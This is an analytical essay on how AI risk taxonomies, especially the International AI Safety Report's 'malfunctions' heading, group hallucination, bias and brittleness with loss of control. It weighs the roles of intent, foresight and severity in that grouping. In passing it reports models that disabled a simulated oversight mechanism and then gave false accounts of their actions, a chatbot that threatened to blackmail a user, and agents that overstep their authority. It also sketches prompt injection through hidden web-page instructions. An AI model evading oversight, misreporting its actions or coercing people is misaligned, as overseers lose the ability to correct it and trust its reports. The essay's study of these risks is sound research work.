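# Everyday AI Failures and Loss of Control in the Same Risk Category

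## The malfunction category and the failures filed under it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems go wrong in very different ways. A chatbot may cite a court case that never happened. A program that ranks patients for extra care may underrate the needs of one ethnic group. In scenarios that have worried computer scientists since Alan Turing, a highly capable system may act outside anyone's control, with no practical way to regain it. Some influential lists of AI risks put failures like these under one heading. The most prominent, the International AI Safety Report, puts them under "malfunctions".

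Readers may see failures grouped under one heading as larger and smaller versions of the same problem. That may be right, since in each case a system does something its makers did not want. But the grouping may mislead readers if a false citation and an uncontrollable system have different causes and need different prevention, as well as doing different amounts of damage.

### What a risk taxonomy is for

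A risk taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts the harms AI might cause into named categories. Its most basic use is to prevent misunderstandings. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 entries from 74 documents that classify AI risks, and found that the documents used terms inconsistently. "Privacy", for instance, could refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to citizens' freedom from government surveillance. Psychologists call it the jingle-jangle fallacy when people use one word for different things, or different words for one thing.

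Developers can use a taxonomy as a checklist when they review a design, and regulators can use one to clarify vague terms such as "harm" and "high-risk". Auditors can build a test programme around its categories, and researchers can use it to find risks that few people are studying. The United States and the European Union wrote in a joint roadmap that shared taxonomies are essential for their approaches to AI risk to work together. Slattery and colleagues recommend most of these uses but did not observe them in practice, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort a new risk into the same category.

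The average scheme also covers only 8 of the repository's 24 sub-domains, and the broadest covers 20. The repository doesn't record how likely or how severe each risk is, so a nuisance and a catastrophe can be listed next to each other. This is harmless in a checklist, but it matters more when someone gives a whole category one budget, one team or one chapter of a law.

### The International Report's three categories

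World leaders commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the International Report) at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An advisory panel with nominees from some 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. They recommend no policies. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was followed by the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and a second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Each went before a summit of governments, in Seoul, Paris and India respectively, so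 the report's table of contents has an unusually wide reach.

All three editions divide risks into the same three main categories. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI, such as fraudsters, hackers and people trying to make biological weapons. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the spread of AI through society and the economy. Malfunctions cover harm that comes from the system itself.

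The wording of that last boundary has changed. In January 2025, Bengio defined malfunctions by intention, as causing unintended harm, which can happen even when users mean no harm. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined them by behaviour, as cases where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. The two definitions may not cover the same cases.

### What stood under malfunctions in each edition

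In the interim edition of May 2024, the malfunction category had three sub-headings: "Risks from product functionality issues", "Risks from bias and underrepresentation" and "Loss of control". The first concerned products and their buyers as much as models. Bengio traced the harm to confusion over what a system can do, and borrowed a table of failure modes that covers impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after release and overstated claims by the seller. In the leading example, OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and some lawyers took that as a reason to use it at work. It did substantially worse when other researchers compared it with people who had passed the exam on their first attempt. Lawyers who relied on it in practice faced professional consequences for its errors, including inaccurate citations.

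By January 2025, the first sub-heading had become "Reliability issues". Bengio defined reliability as a system's ability to perform its intended function consistently, and listed three kinds of failure: hallucination, failures of common-sense reasoning, and failures of contextual knowledge, such as outdated information. Bengio kept misled buyers as one of two causes of these failures, along with technical limitations. Bias kept its own sub-heading and a long discussion, which covered race, gender, age, disability and political opinion and drew on older, single-purpose systems as well as chatbots.

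The February 2026 edition has only two sub-headings, "Reliability challenges" and "Loss of control". The list of reliability failures has grown to five kinds: hallucination, basic reasoning failure, failure on unfamiliar inputs, tool use failure and failures among several interacting systems. The last two involve AI agents, which take actions such as running code or sending messages instead of only producing text. In one tool use failure, an agent passed a user's private image to an outside service. Bengio and colleagues stress that an agent's mistakes can do harm before a human can step in, so the reliability heading now covers more than wrong answers.

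The writers dropped bias because they narrowed the scope after consultation, not because they concluded that it isn't a malfunction. The new scope is "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias among the topics this excluded, along with environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The writers wanted to complement other assessments of those broader concerns, including the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. Bias still appears in the 2026 table of reliability failures, where one example of hallucination is inaccurate and biased medical information.

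Loss of control has kept the same sub-heading throughout, but its definition has shifted:

- In May 2024, Bengio described scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once it is clear that they are causing harm.
- In January 2025, Bengio described one or more systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.
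- In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described systems outside anyone's control where regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible.

The newest wording covers a disaster from which people eventually recover at great expense, but none of the three wordings covers a system that its operators simply switch off.

In 2025 Bengio separated "active" loss of control, where a system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, where people hand decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or trust them so much that they stop checking. Most of the discussion concerned the active kind. The 2026 edition includes only the active kind under loss of control and covers some scenarios like the passive kind under risks to human autonomy, which is a systemic risk. A situation in which people are no longer in charge can therefore fall into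 either of two top-level categories, depending on how it came about.

### The writers' own caveats

Bengio and colleagues call their categories "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and they add that a risk's inclusion does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response. Prompt injection attacks show how the categories overlap, because they involve both a malicious attacker and a malfunctioning agent. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page then acts against its user. The 2026 edition describes the attack in a box inside the reliability section and refers readers to the section on cyberattacks for more.

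The categories are presented as a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. This is a more demanding standard than convenience, because it implies that harms in the same category should come about in related ways, and it is fair to ask whether they do.

The writers distinguish the loss-of-control scenarios they discuss from current cases of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways, which they cover in the reliability section. Present systems sometimes produce outputs that conflict with what developers or users intend. The scenarios would require much greater capabilities, a tendency to use them against oversight, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do harm. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the writers judged that current systems lacked those capabilities.

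In practice the line is less clear than the caveat suggests. Much of the evidence in the loss-of-control section comes from present behaviour, including an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin him, and laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The paper treats such episodes as possible early signs of loss of control, and says it is unclear whether the chatbot's threats foreshadow anything worse. But small, present-day misbehaviour appears under both sub-headings, and the paper gives no rule for deciding where a case belongs. This is a narrower problem than confusing a bad citation with an uncontrollable system, which would be an unfair accusation.

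### Basic terms

Authors use different names for several of these failures. A hallucination is false or invented content that a model presents as fact, though some researchers prefer the term "confabulation". Bias is systematic error that favours some groups or views over others. Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when inputs differ from the training data, and engineers also call this out-of-distribution failure or poor robustness.

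A reliability failure ordinarily means that a system does not do its task correctly or consistently. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define reliability more broadly, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Under that definition, an agent that finishes its task by forbidden means is also unreliable.

Misalignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Whose intentions count depends on the context, and the three groups may disagree. Misalignment can occur without loss of control. The writers themselves describe the chatbot that made threats as misaligned, but its developer could still change it or turn it off. Reward hacking is a related fault in which a model scores well on a training or test objective by taking a shortcut instead of doing the intended task.

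In a competence failure, a system causes harm by doing the intended task badly, whereas in a goal failure it competently pursues something other than what people intended. Hallucination and brittleness usually look like competence failures, and reward hacking usually looks like a goal failure, but it may be hard to tell from the outside which kind of failure produced a wrong answer.

### The MIT repository's seventh domain

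The International Report is not alone in grouping failures this way. The AI Risk Repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts its entries into seven domains by type of hazard or harm (a separate scheme sorts them by cause). The seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", has six sub-domains:

- AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values
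- AI possessing dangerous capabilities
- Lack of capability or robustness
- Lack of transparency or interpretability
- AI welfare and rights
- Multi-agent risks

This category is more varied than anything in the International Report. It includes both too little ability, as in lack of robustness, and too much, as in dangerous capabilities. It also includes AI welfare, which concerns harm done to AI systems if any turn out to be sentient, and which hardly counts as a system failure. All six risks concern the AI system itself rather than the people who use it or the society around it.

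How the compilers built the scheme helps explain the mixture. Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, in which they took an existing taxonomy, tried to code their collected risks against it, and changed it until the risks fitted. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, whose six areas correspond closely to the repository's first six domains. They added the seventh for material that didn't fit well in the older scheme. A category created that way is likely to be as much a collection of leftovers as a natural grouping. Still, more than three quarters of the documents the compilers reviewed contain something that belongs in it. AI welfare appears in 3% of the documents and multi-agent risks in 7%.

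The two schemes agree on one grouping and differ on others.

| Failure | Bengio, May 2024 | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Slattery and colleagues, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Malfunctions: product functionality | Malfunctions: reliability | Malfunctions: reliability | Domain 3, misinformation |
| Bias | Malfunctions: bias | Malfunctions: bias | No heading of its own | Domain 1, discrimination and toxicity |
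| Brittleness | Malfunctions: product functionality | Not a listed type of reliability issue | Malfunctions: reliability | Domain 7, lack of capability or robustness |
| Misaligned goals | Malfunctions: loss of control | Malfunctions: loss of control | Malfunctions: loss of control | Domain 7, AI pursuing its own goals |

Both schemes put brittleness in the same top-level category as misaligned goals. They differ on hallucination and bias because the MIT domains group risks by type of harm. A false statement misleads someone, an unfair score disadvantages someone, and the MIT scheme has a domain for each of these harms. A scheme that groups risks by their source has more reason to keep all four problems together. Slattery and colleagues also allow a single risk to span several domains, so the last column shows the domain that fits each failure best, though others may also apply.

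### From "accident" to "malfunction"

The grouping is older than either scheme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, set much of the agenda for technical work in the years after. It used "accident" to mean unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and described five research problems under that term: avoiding harmful side effects, avoiding reward hacking, supervising a system when feedback is expensive, exploring safely, and coping with inputs unlike the training data. Brittleness and reward hacking were therefore grouped together from the start. The grouping was practical, because designers encounter both as ways in which a machine-learning system does what nobody wanted.

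In a 2019 essay for the website Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe observed that people tended to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that this division left out harms that cannot be blamed on a single faulty system or ill-meaning person, such as the pressure AI might put on relations between rival states. They called these structural risks. The three categories closely match the International Report's malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. The similarity suggests that the report's categories derive from the earlier ones, though different writers could also arrive at such a division independently.

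The interim edition put bias and loss of control together under malfunctions, but it could have kept them separate, as the British government had done seven months earlier. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the government issued a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Its main risk headings were societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and it placed bias under societal harms. The declaration that governments issued at the summit made a similar distinction. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the declaration emphasised misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity as risks at the frontier, and recognised fairness, accountability and privacy as broader impacts. The 2026 edition has since partly reversed the interim edition's grouping.

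### Five test cases

Arguments about the heading go better with particular failures in view. Five cases span the range:

1. **The legal brief.** A lawyer files a brief that cites precedents which a language model invented.
2. **The health tool.** A program that estimates medical need underrates the needs of patients from marginalised racial and ethnic groups.
3. **The image classifier.** A system that labels pictures correctly in training conditions mislabels them when the lighting changes.
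4. **The overreaching agent.** An AI agent exceeds the authority its user gave it in order to finish a task, and its operators notice and stop it.
5. **The unrecoverable system.** An AI system operates outside anyone's control, and no one can bring it back.

Three of the cases come from the International Report's lists of documented failures. The invented precedents appear in the reliability tables of both full editions, the classifier in the 2026 table, and the health tool in Bengio's 2025 section on bias. The health tool was a single-purpose system, not general-purpose AI, so it was only marginally within the report's scope even before that scope narrowed. The unrecoverable system is hypothetical and is what every edition has meant by loss of control.

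The overreaching agent is hard to classify. Its operators regained control quickly and with little effort, so it does not count as loss of control under any of the three definitions. The broad 2026 definition of reliability would cover it, since the agent did not function as its user intended. But the agent may have done the task itself well, and its error was to exceed a limit that someone had set, which is much closer to the behaviour in the loss-of-control section than to a false citation. In the MIT scheme it would fit most naturally under AI pursuing its own goals, the same sub-domain as a system that no one can bring back under control.

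## What counts as a malfunction

A malfunction is a departure from a function, so identifying one requires knowing what the thing is for. This is easy with a toaster, because the maker and the buyer want the same thing from it. A general-purpose AI system is harder to judge because it can fully meet one standard while falling well short of another. At least four standards could apply: the objective its training optimised, the specification its developer had in mind, the user's intention, and the norms of the surrounding society.

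### Failing at the job and doing it harmfully

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) divides malfunctions into two kinds. A dysfunction occurs when an object does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from objects of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth sometimes fails to start the engine. A misfunction occurs when an object does its job but ordinary use also has a harmful and avoidable side effect. One model of film camera took good pictures but overheated and could burn its owner. One kitchen range cooked food properly but scorched the floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield.

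An unwanted side effect counts as a malfunction only if it is avoidable. Few people would say that every petrol car is malfunctioning, even though carmakers know their cars pollute and nobody wants the pollution. Floridi and colleagues point out that other ovens cook without damaging floors, while an engine that burns petrol can't run without exhaust. An alternative only counts if it is about as useful and people can get it without extraordinary effort, so what counts as a malfunction may change over time. As clean vehicles become cheap and common, exhaust may come to look like a malfunction.

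The three philosophers treat safety as a constraint on how an object does its job, separate from the job itself. Overheating would be a failure to function if a camera's function were to take pictures without hurting anyone, but a function defined that way would need an endless list of things the camera mustn't do (smoke, smell, interfere with other appliances). The distinction helps describe the overreaching agent among the five test cases, which finished its task but broke a constraint.

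Their main claim is that an individual copy of a program cannot malfunction. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Every copy adds correctly, so no copy is worse than the others. The error is in the design, and the designer is responsible for it. They allow only that a whole type of software may misfunction, if it has a side effect that a similar product lacks. Fresco and Primiero had already concluded in *Miscomputation* (2013) that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts usually understand it, is only one of several types of computing error.

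Copies of an AI model are also alike, so on this account the chatbot that invented precedents for a lawyer was no more broken than any other copy of the same model. We still have to ask whether a comparable model would have avoided the error. Models differ in how often they get facts wrong, but Bengio and colleagues report that even leading ones still give confident, incorrect answers at significant rates, and that no combination of methods yet makes them reliable enough for critical uses. If we extend the car example to chatbots, errors that a rival product would have avoided are malfunctions and the rest are closer to exhaust fumes, which is strange because the first entry in the category is false output.

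De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for ordinary programs. They think it assumes that software is a self-contained unit through which an engineer completely controls a machine. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people and processes shape how it runs, so its performance can vary without a hardware failure or a design error. According to the project's website, Understanding Software (2025), there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who, if anyone, could have anticipated it.

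The assumption of complete control is even weaker for models that learn from data. A reviewer could find the plus sign where the programmer meant to multiply, but a trained model may have no equivalent line. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot fully predict or control how such a model will behave. It therefore seems reasonable to let "malfunction" cover design errors as well as broken copies. But choosing this broad meaning has a drawback, which car engineers avoided by keeping two separate standards.

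### Two standards for car safety

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address different causes of vehicle hazards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or a software bug that releases the brakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when everything works as built but the design is insufficient for the situation, such as when a camera works but its software fails to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers call this field the safety of the intended functionality. It covers gaps in the specification, limits on performance, and misuse that designers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much.

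Car engineers would therefore put most of the malfunction category under the standard that does not cover malfunctions. The image classifier that fails in new lighting has no broken part. Neither did the health tool, whose scores followed from its design. The invented precedents came from a model that was working normally, and a lawyer who files them without checking is a fairly good example of foreseeable misuse. Even the unrecoverable system need not involve a fault, since developers can create one by specifying a goal that differs from the one they meant. A corrupted copy of a model would be a fault in the strict sense, but none of the five test cases is like that.

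This gives some support to defenders of the heading, because a distinction that working engineers drew for practical reasons groups false citations with misaligned goals. It also shows how the word "malfunction" can mislead, by suggesting a defective part that someone could find and replace.

The comparison with cars is limited because a carmaker has to say what a driving function is supposed to do and under what conditions, which a developer of general-purpose AI largely can't. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, raises this problem in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 edition of the International Report. He draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that the most serious software problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or should not do, and he regards generative AI as the extreme case.

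Ordinary products also don't count as malfunctioning when they fail at odd uses. Floridi and colleagues note that a telephone that makes a poor doorstop isn't a malfunctioning doorstop, because neither its designer nor common usage made it a doorstop. This exception rarely applies to chatbots, because developers offer them for almost everything and people use them that way.

### Hard cases under four standards

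Four cases show how far the candidate standards diverge. The last two are kinds of loss of control that differ from the usual scenario.

| Case | Training objective | Developer's specification | User's intention | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes likely but false text | Often met | Usually not met | Usually not met | Usually not met |
| A model faithfully reproduces bias in its data | Met | Depends on whether it mentions fairness | Sometimes met | Not met |
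| A system escapes control because someone told it to | Unclear | Not met, unless the developer gave the order | Met, at least at first | Not met |
| People hand over decisions to systems that work well | Met | Met | Met | Perhaps not met, but through no failure of the system |

**Likely but false text.** When a language model invents a precedent for a legal brief, it fails by the standards of its developer and the lawyer, who both wanted real cases. The same output would have satisfied a novelist who wanted a convincing fictional precedent. It may also meet the objective of the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, because a plausible invented precedent may be a good prediction of what a brief would contain. But hardly anyone would accept the training objective as the final standard, because developers choose it as a means to something else. That standard would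 also make reward hacking a success, since a model that finds a shortcut to a high score has done what the objective rewards.

Most of the nine sources of bias that Bengio lists make a model inaccurate about some group. For example, a classifier trained mainly on images of men may do badly on images of women. Such a model falls short by almost any standard. But a model with historical bias, such as one trained on a firm's past hiring decisions, may predict very accurately whom the firm would have hired, and the employer may even want that. The only standard it clearly fails is the social one that nobody should repeat unfair decisions.

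Social norms don't provide a single measure either. Bengio notes that fairness has no universally agreed definition, and that mathematical results suggest it may be impossible to satisfy every fairness criterion at once. If so, every system will unavoidably fall short of some criterion. But some researchers argue that several criteria can be largely met together, and empirical studies suggest that reducing bias often reduces accuracy only slightly. Much bias is therefore avoidable, and so counts as a malfunction even on the narrow account.

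Bengio separated active from passive loss of control, then split the active kind in two. Active loss of control is deliberate if someone designed or instructed the system to undermine human control, and unintended otherwise. Researchers have focused mostly on the unintended kind.

The deliberate kind is more plausible than it may sound. One founding figure of modern machine learning has argued that people should not resist being succeeded by AI. Others might want to cause harm, or to protect a system from interference. Bengio and colleagues add that people who grow emotionally attached to AI systems may want to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. In Bengio's example, one motivated person tells a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. If that person changes their mind a week later, the system ignores the new request, as instructed. It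 is then following the user's original intention against their present one, and it's hard to say which should define its function.

This is not a malfunction by the standard of the person who gave the order. If that person meant to cause harm, the case looks like malicious use, but both full editions discuss it under malfunctions.

In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions or stop checking them. Bengio connects this with automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely complacently on automated recommendations, and with competition, which may push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. Each system may do exactly what its developer and users want, and people may stop checking because the systems work so well.

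People may not have lost control in every such case. Bengio defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. People who trust a system too much may still have that ability but never use it, while those who depend on systems they cannot understand have lost at least part of it. In both cases, the problem lies in the relationship between people and machines, so inspecting the machine would not reveal it.

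Bengio and colleagues were therefore right, on conceptual grounds, to remove passive loss of control from the malfunction category in 2026. They kept the deliberate kind, although the word "malfunction" describes it hardly any better. In all the remaining scenarios, a system acts against human control, whether or not it is doing what somebody asked.

### When reliability includes misalignment

Bengio and colleagues adopted a broad definition in 2026, under which a system is reliable if it functions as the developer or user intends. Taken literally, this definition makes unreliability and misalignment overlap almost completely, because any system that tends to act against its developer's or user's intentions is both unreliable and misaligned. The exception is a system that faithfully helps its developer and user do something the rest of society objects to, which is reliable but misaligned.

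Some everyday failures may also count as misalignment. In January 2025, Bengio defined misalignment as an AI's propensity to *use its capabilities* in ways that conflict with human intentions or values, which seems to exclude errors caused by a lack of ability. The 2026 wording refers to behaviours in general, so a habit of inventing citations now appears to qualify, because it conflicts with what users intend. But elsewhere in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that misaligned systems have *goals* that conflict with people's intentions, a much narrower criterion that would exclude most false citations.

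The phrase "developer or user" raises a smaller difficulty. Suppose a user asks for something the developer has forbidden, and the system refuses. It has functioned as the developer intended but not as the user intended. If satisfying either of them is enough, the system would have been reliable whether it refused or complied, and if it has to satisfy both, it couldn't have been reliable either way.

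The writers probably didn't mean the heading literally, since they treat loss of control as distinct from present-day unintended behaviour. But a defender of the heading could use the literal reading. If reliability means doing what people intend, a system that works against its overseers is as unreliable as a system can be, and it belongs on the same scale as the legal brief. "Unreliable" then becomes a very uninformative term, because it applies equally to a classifier that makes mistakes in dim light and an agent that disables its monitor, and someone who has to deal with either would want to know which it was.

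### The argument from intent

None of the editions sets out a formal argument for the heading, but Bengio's definition of malfunctions as causes of unintended harm suggests one:

1. Harms from AI differ according to whether a human being intended them.
2. Nobody intends the harms that come from unreliable, biased or uncontrollable systems.
3. These harms therefore belong together, apart from malicious use.

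The second premise is false when loss of control happens because someone instructed the AI to cause it, at least if that person wants the result. This exception is fairly small, and an editor could remove it by moving such cases to malicious use.

The step to the conclusion has a bigger gap, because absence of intent separates malfunctions from malicious use but not from systemic risks. The International Report files job losses and environmental damage from AI under systemic risks, though nobody intends most of the harm AI may cause in these areas. The argument therefore needs a further condition, that the harm comes from how the system itself behaves. Passive loss of control shows why this condition matters, since it is unintended but involves no misbehaving system. It fits the 2025 definition, which is based on unintended harm, but not the 2026 definition, which is based on systems that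 fail or behave unexpectedly. The new definition is therefore consistent with the removal of passive loss of control, although the report doesn't present one as the reason for the other.

### Foreseen but not intended

The first premise has drawn the most criticism because intention comes in degrees. Someone may want a harm, expect it and carry on, or decline to look into it. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) made this complaint in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He argued that "accident" makes a painfully obvious risk sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world. He expected something in between. Almost nobody wants a catastrophe, he thought, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of one for a large personal benefit.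 He considered reckless deployment the default for any unregulated technology whose harms fall largely on other people.

Many of the replies were about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes mentioned the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, which assigned plenty of blame. Ordinary usage seems to support them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, defines accident risks as risks from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and doesn't mention whether anyone foresaw them. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and clarified that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

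He has the better case on that point, and Byrnes agreed with him. If two countries fight a war, both using advanced AI, and humanity dies in the crossfire, every system may have done what its operators wanted, and neither side need have been malicious. This objection applies less to the International Report than to the older pair of terms, because the report has a third category for systemic risks. It also discusses competitive pressure in its sections on loss of control. But a policymaker who reads only the headings could easily miss that discussion and might conclude that loss of control is a technical defect for engineers to fix, when the pressure to deploy early is part of the problem.

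Dobbe made a similar criticism of the International Report's statement that serious risks can arise from malfunctions "even when users have no intention to cause harm". He objected that it leaves unclear whose intentions and responsibilities matter. Lay users can't be expected to spot a built-in fault. But once a type of malfunction is known, developers can foresee it, and those who build and deploy the system become responsible for preventing the harm. He warned that readers could take this wording's emphasis on users as shifting responsibility onto users. Safety researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in that position, who absorbs the blame for a failure elsewhere in the system.

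This criticism of the sentence he quotes may be a little harsh. In context, the sentence contrasts malfunctions with malicious use, and a developer can be fully to blame for a harm that users didn't intend. But the sentence does leave the developer out, which matters more in some cases than in others. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, so it's fair that they share the blame for invented ones, but the patients whose needs the health tool underrated had no way to check anything.

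The point about foresight is strongest for the most extreme case, in which loss of control leads to human extinction. Bengio notes that several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that loss of control was among the concerns behind it. Even if developers didn't intend such a disaster, they could hardly claim that they hadn't foreseen it.

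Foresight still doesn't determine whether something is a malfunction. Carmakers foresee exhaust, and the makers of the floor-scorching oven presumably did not foresee the damage, yet only the oven misfunctions. Foresight does affect who should answer for the harm. A taxonomy can classify a failure by what the system did and leave blame to courts and regulators, as long as nobody takes the label "unintended" to mean that no one is at fault.

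### What the absence of intent tells policymakers

The best defense of the heading is practical. Byrnes found that newcomers tend to assume that any AI catastrophe must be caused by someone who wants it, and keep assuming this after repeated correction. Someone who believes this will concentrate on bad actors by vetting customers, training models to refuse dangerous requests, and watching for suspicious use. Those measures may work well against malicious use, but they would not have helped the lawyer, an honest customer with an innocent request, or the patients of a well-meaning hospital. Nor would they stop a misaligned system whose operators were trying to keep it under control. In all of these cases, someone has to change the system or where and how people use it.

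Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, offered a variation in which a would-be dictator builds a powerful AI system to seize control, and it doesn't obey him. Bensinger counted this as an accident, because the dictator's wishes don't affect what happens once the system doesn't follow them. Police who caught every ill-meaning user would have stopped the dictator, but the same system would be just as dangerous with a well-meaning user.

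This supports grouping the failures, even if the objections from Krueger and Dobbe are right. Neither of them thinks that policing users would be enough, and both want more attention on the people who build and release AI systems. The support is limited, because policing users could be insufficient for all the remaining failures even if they call for different responses. Loss of control on instruction is again the exception, since checks on who can give a powerful system its orders would help directly. In January 2025, Bengio found that researchers had done little work on safeguards of that kind.

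## Differences in severity

Failures in the malfunction category can differ enormously in the damage they do, even though policing bad actors would prevent hardly any of them. A lawyer who files precedents that an AI invented may have to pay a fine. If nobody can regain control of a powerful AI system, everyone may suffer.

People use "severity" to mean several things at once: how much harm a failure does each time it happens, how many people it harms, and whether the harm can be undone. Probability is strictly separate, but people who call a risk serious often mean partly that it is likely. The five test cases differ on each of these.

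| Case | Harm each time | People affected | Can anyone undo it? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal brief | Usually small | The lawyer, a client and a court | Mostly, by filing a corrected brief | Has happened |
| Health tool | Up to serious illness | Many patients | A hospital can correct the tool, but not always the effects of missed care | Has happened |
| Image classifier | Depends on what someone does with the label | Depends on where it is in use | Depends on the use | Has happened |
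| Overreaching agent | Limited if operators notice quickly | The user, and perhaps outsiders | Operators can stop the agent, but not always reverse what it did | Has happened |
| Unrecoverable system | Possibly extreme | Possibly everyone | No | Unknown |

The classifier's row has few definite entries because the severity of an error depends at least as much on how the classifier is used as on the error itself. The same error may spoil a photo album or cause a car to miss a pedestrian.

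Bengio and colleagues write that some of the risks they cover have already caused documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. Reliability failures mostly belong to the first group and loss of control to the second. In January 2025, Bengio reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was within several years. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its potential severity made it worth attention. This disagreement is mainly about likelihood, since someone can think loss of control very unlikely without thinking it would be mild. Some of it may also come from people imagining different events, which is one reason to grade loss of control by degree.

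### Two risks with the same expected cost

One way to compare common faults with rare disasters is to multiply the size of each loss by its probability, which gives an expected loss. Here are two invented risks:

- An everyday failure happens a million times a year and costs $100 each time. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × $100 = $100 million a year.
- A rare failure has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is 1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

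If engineers halved the number of everyday failures, the combined expected loss would fall from $200 million a year to $150 million, a worthwhile reduction. The loss in the worst possible year would barely change, falling from $100.1 billion to $100.05 billion. Someone who looked only at expected losses would miss this difference and pay the same to remove either risk.

The two risks also differ in how easily they can be measured. A month of records is enough to estimate the rate of the everyday failure and to check whether a fix has worked. The rare failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and gives no sign beforehand, so there is a 90% chance that a century would pass without any evidence of it. Someone would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000, so a clean record is very weak evidence that a rare risk is low.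 Real loss of control may give more warning than this if weaker systems misbehave first in revealing ways.

The example also assumes that people could recover from the loss. After a $100 billion loss, survivors can rebuild, borrow and make up the difference in later years. Averages are a good guide when gains and losses can even out over many years, but after an irreversible disaster there may be no later years.

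Attempts to put a dollar value on such a loss give odd results. American regulators value each death they prevent at very roughly $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction would justify spending $80 trillion a year, which is most of what the world economy produces. A 1-in-10-million chance would justify $8 billion a year. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows. The $10 million figure is also based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves in a world that carries on, so it's doubtful that it applies to extinction.

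Expected loss is still useful for comparing reliability failures with each other, and people who refuse to use it at all will probably spend money badly. But it works poorly for comparing a false citation with an AI system that people can't regain control of.

### What incident reports can count

The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public and specialists about harm involving AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that sorts 1,600 of these incidents using the categories of the MIT repository. According to the AI Incident Database, a language model processes each incident in two steps. It first summarises the incident, lists the harms and assigns the incident to a sub-domain. It then rates the severity of each type of harm separately, from negligible to catastrophic.

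The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the "overwhelming majority" of incidents reported from 2015 to 2025 in the repository's seventh domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations, involved a lack of capability or robustness. Systems pursuing goals of their own can therefore account for only a small share of these incidents. Reliability failures probably outnumber cases of misaligned goals by even more than this, because the MIT scheme puts false information and bias in other domains.

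The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But malicious actors accounted for a growing proportion of such incidents over about five years, so the rise doesn't show that malfunctions are getting worse.

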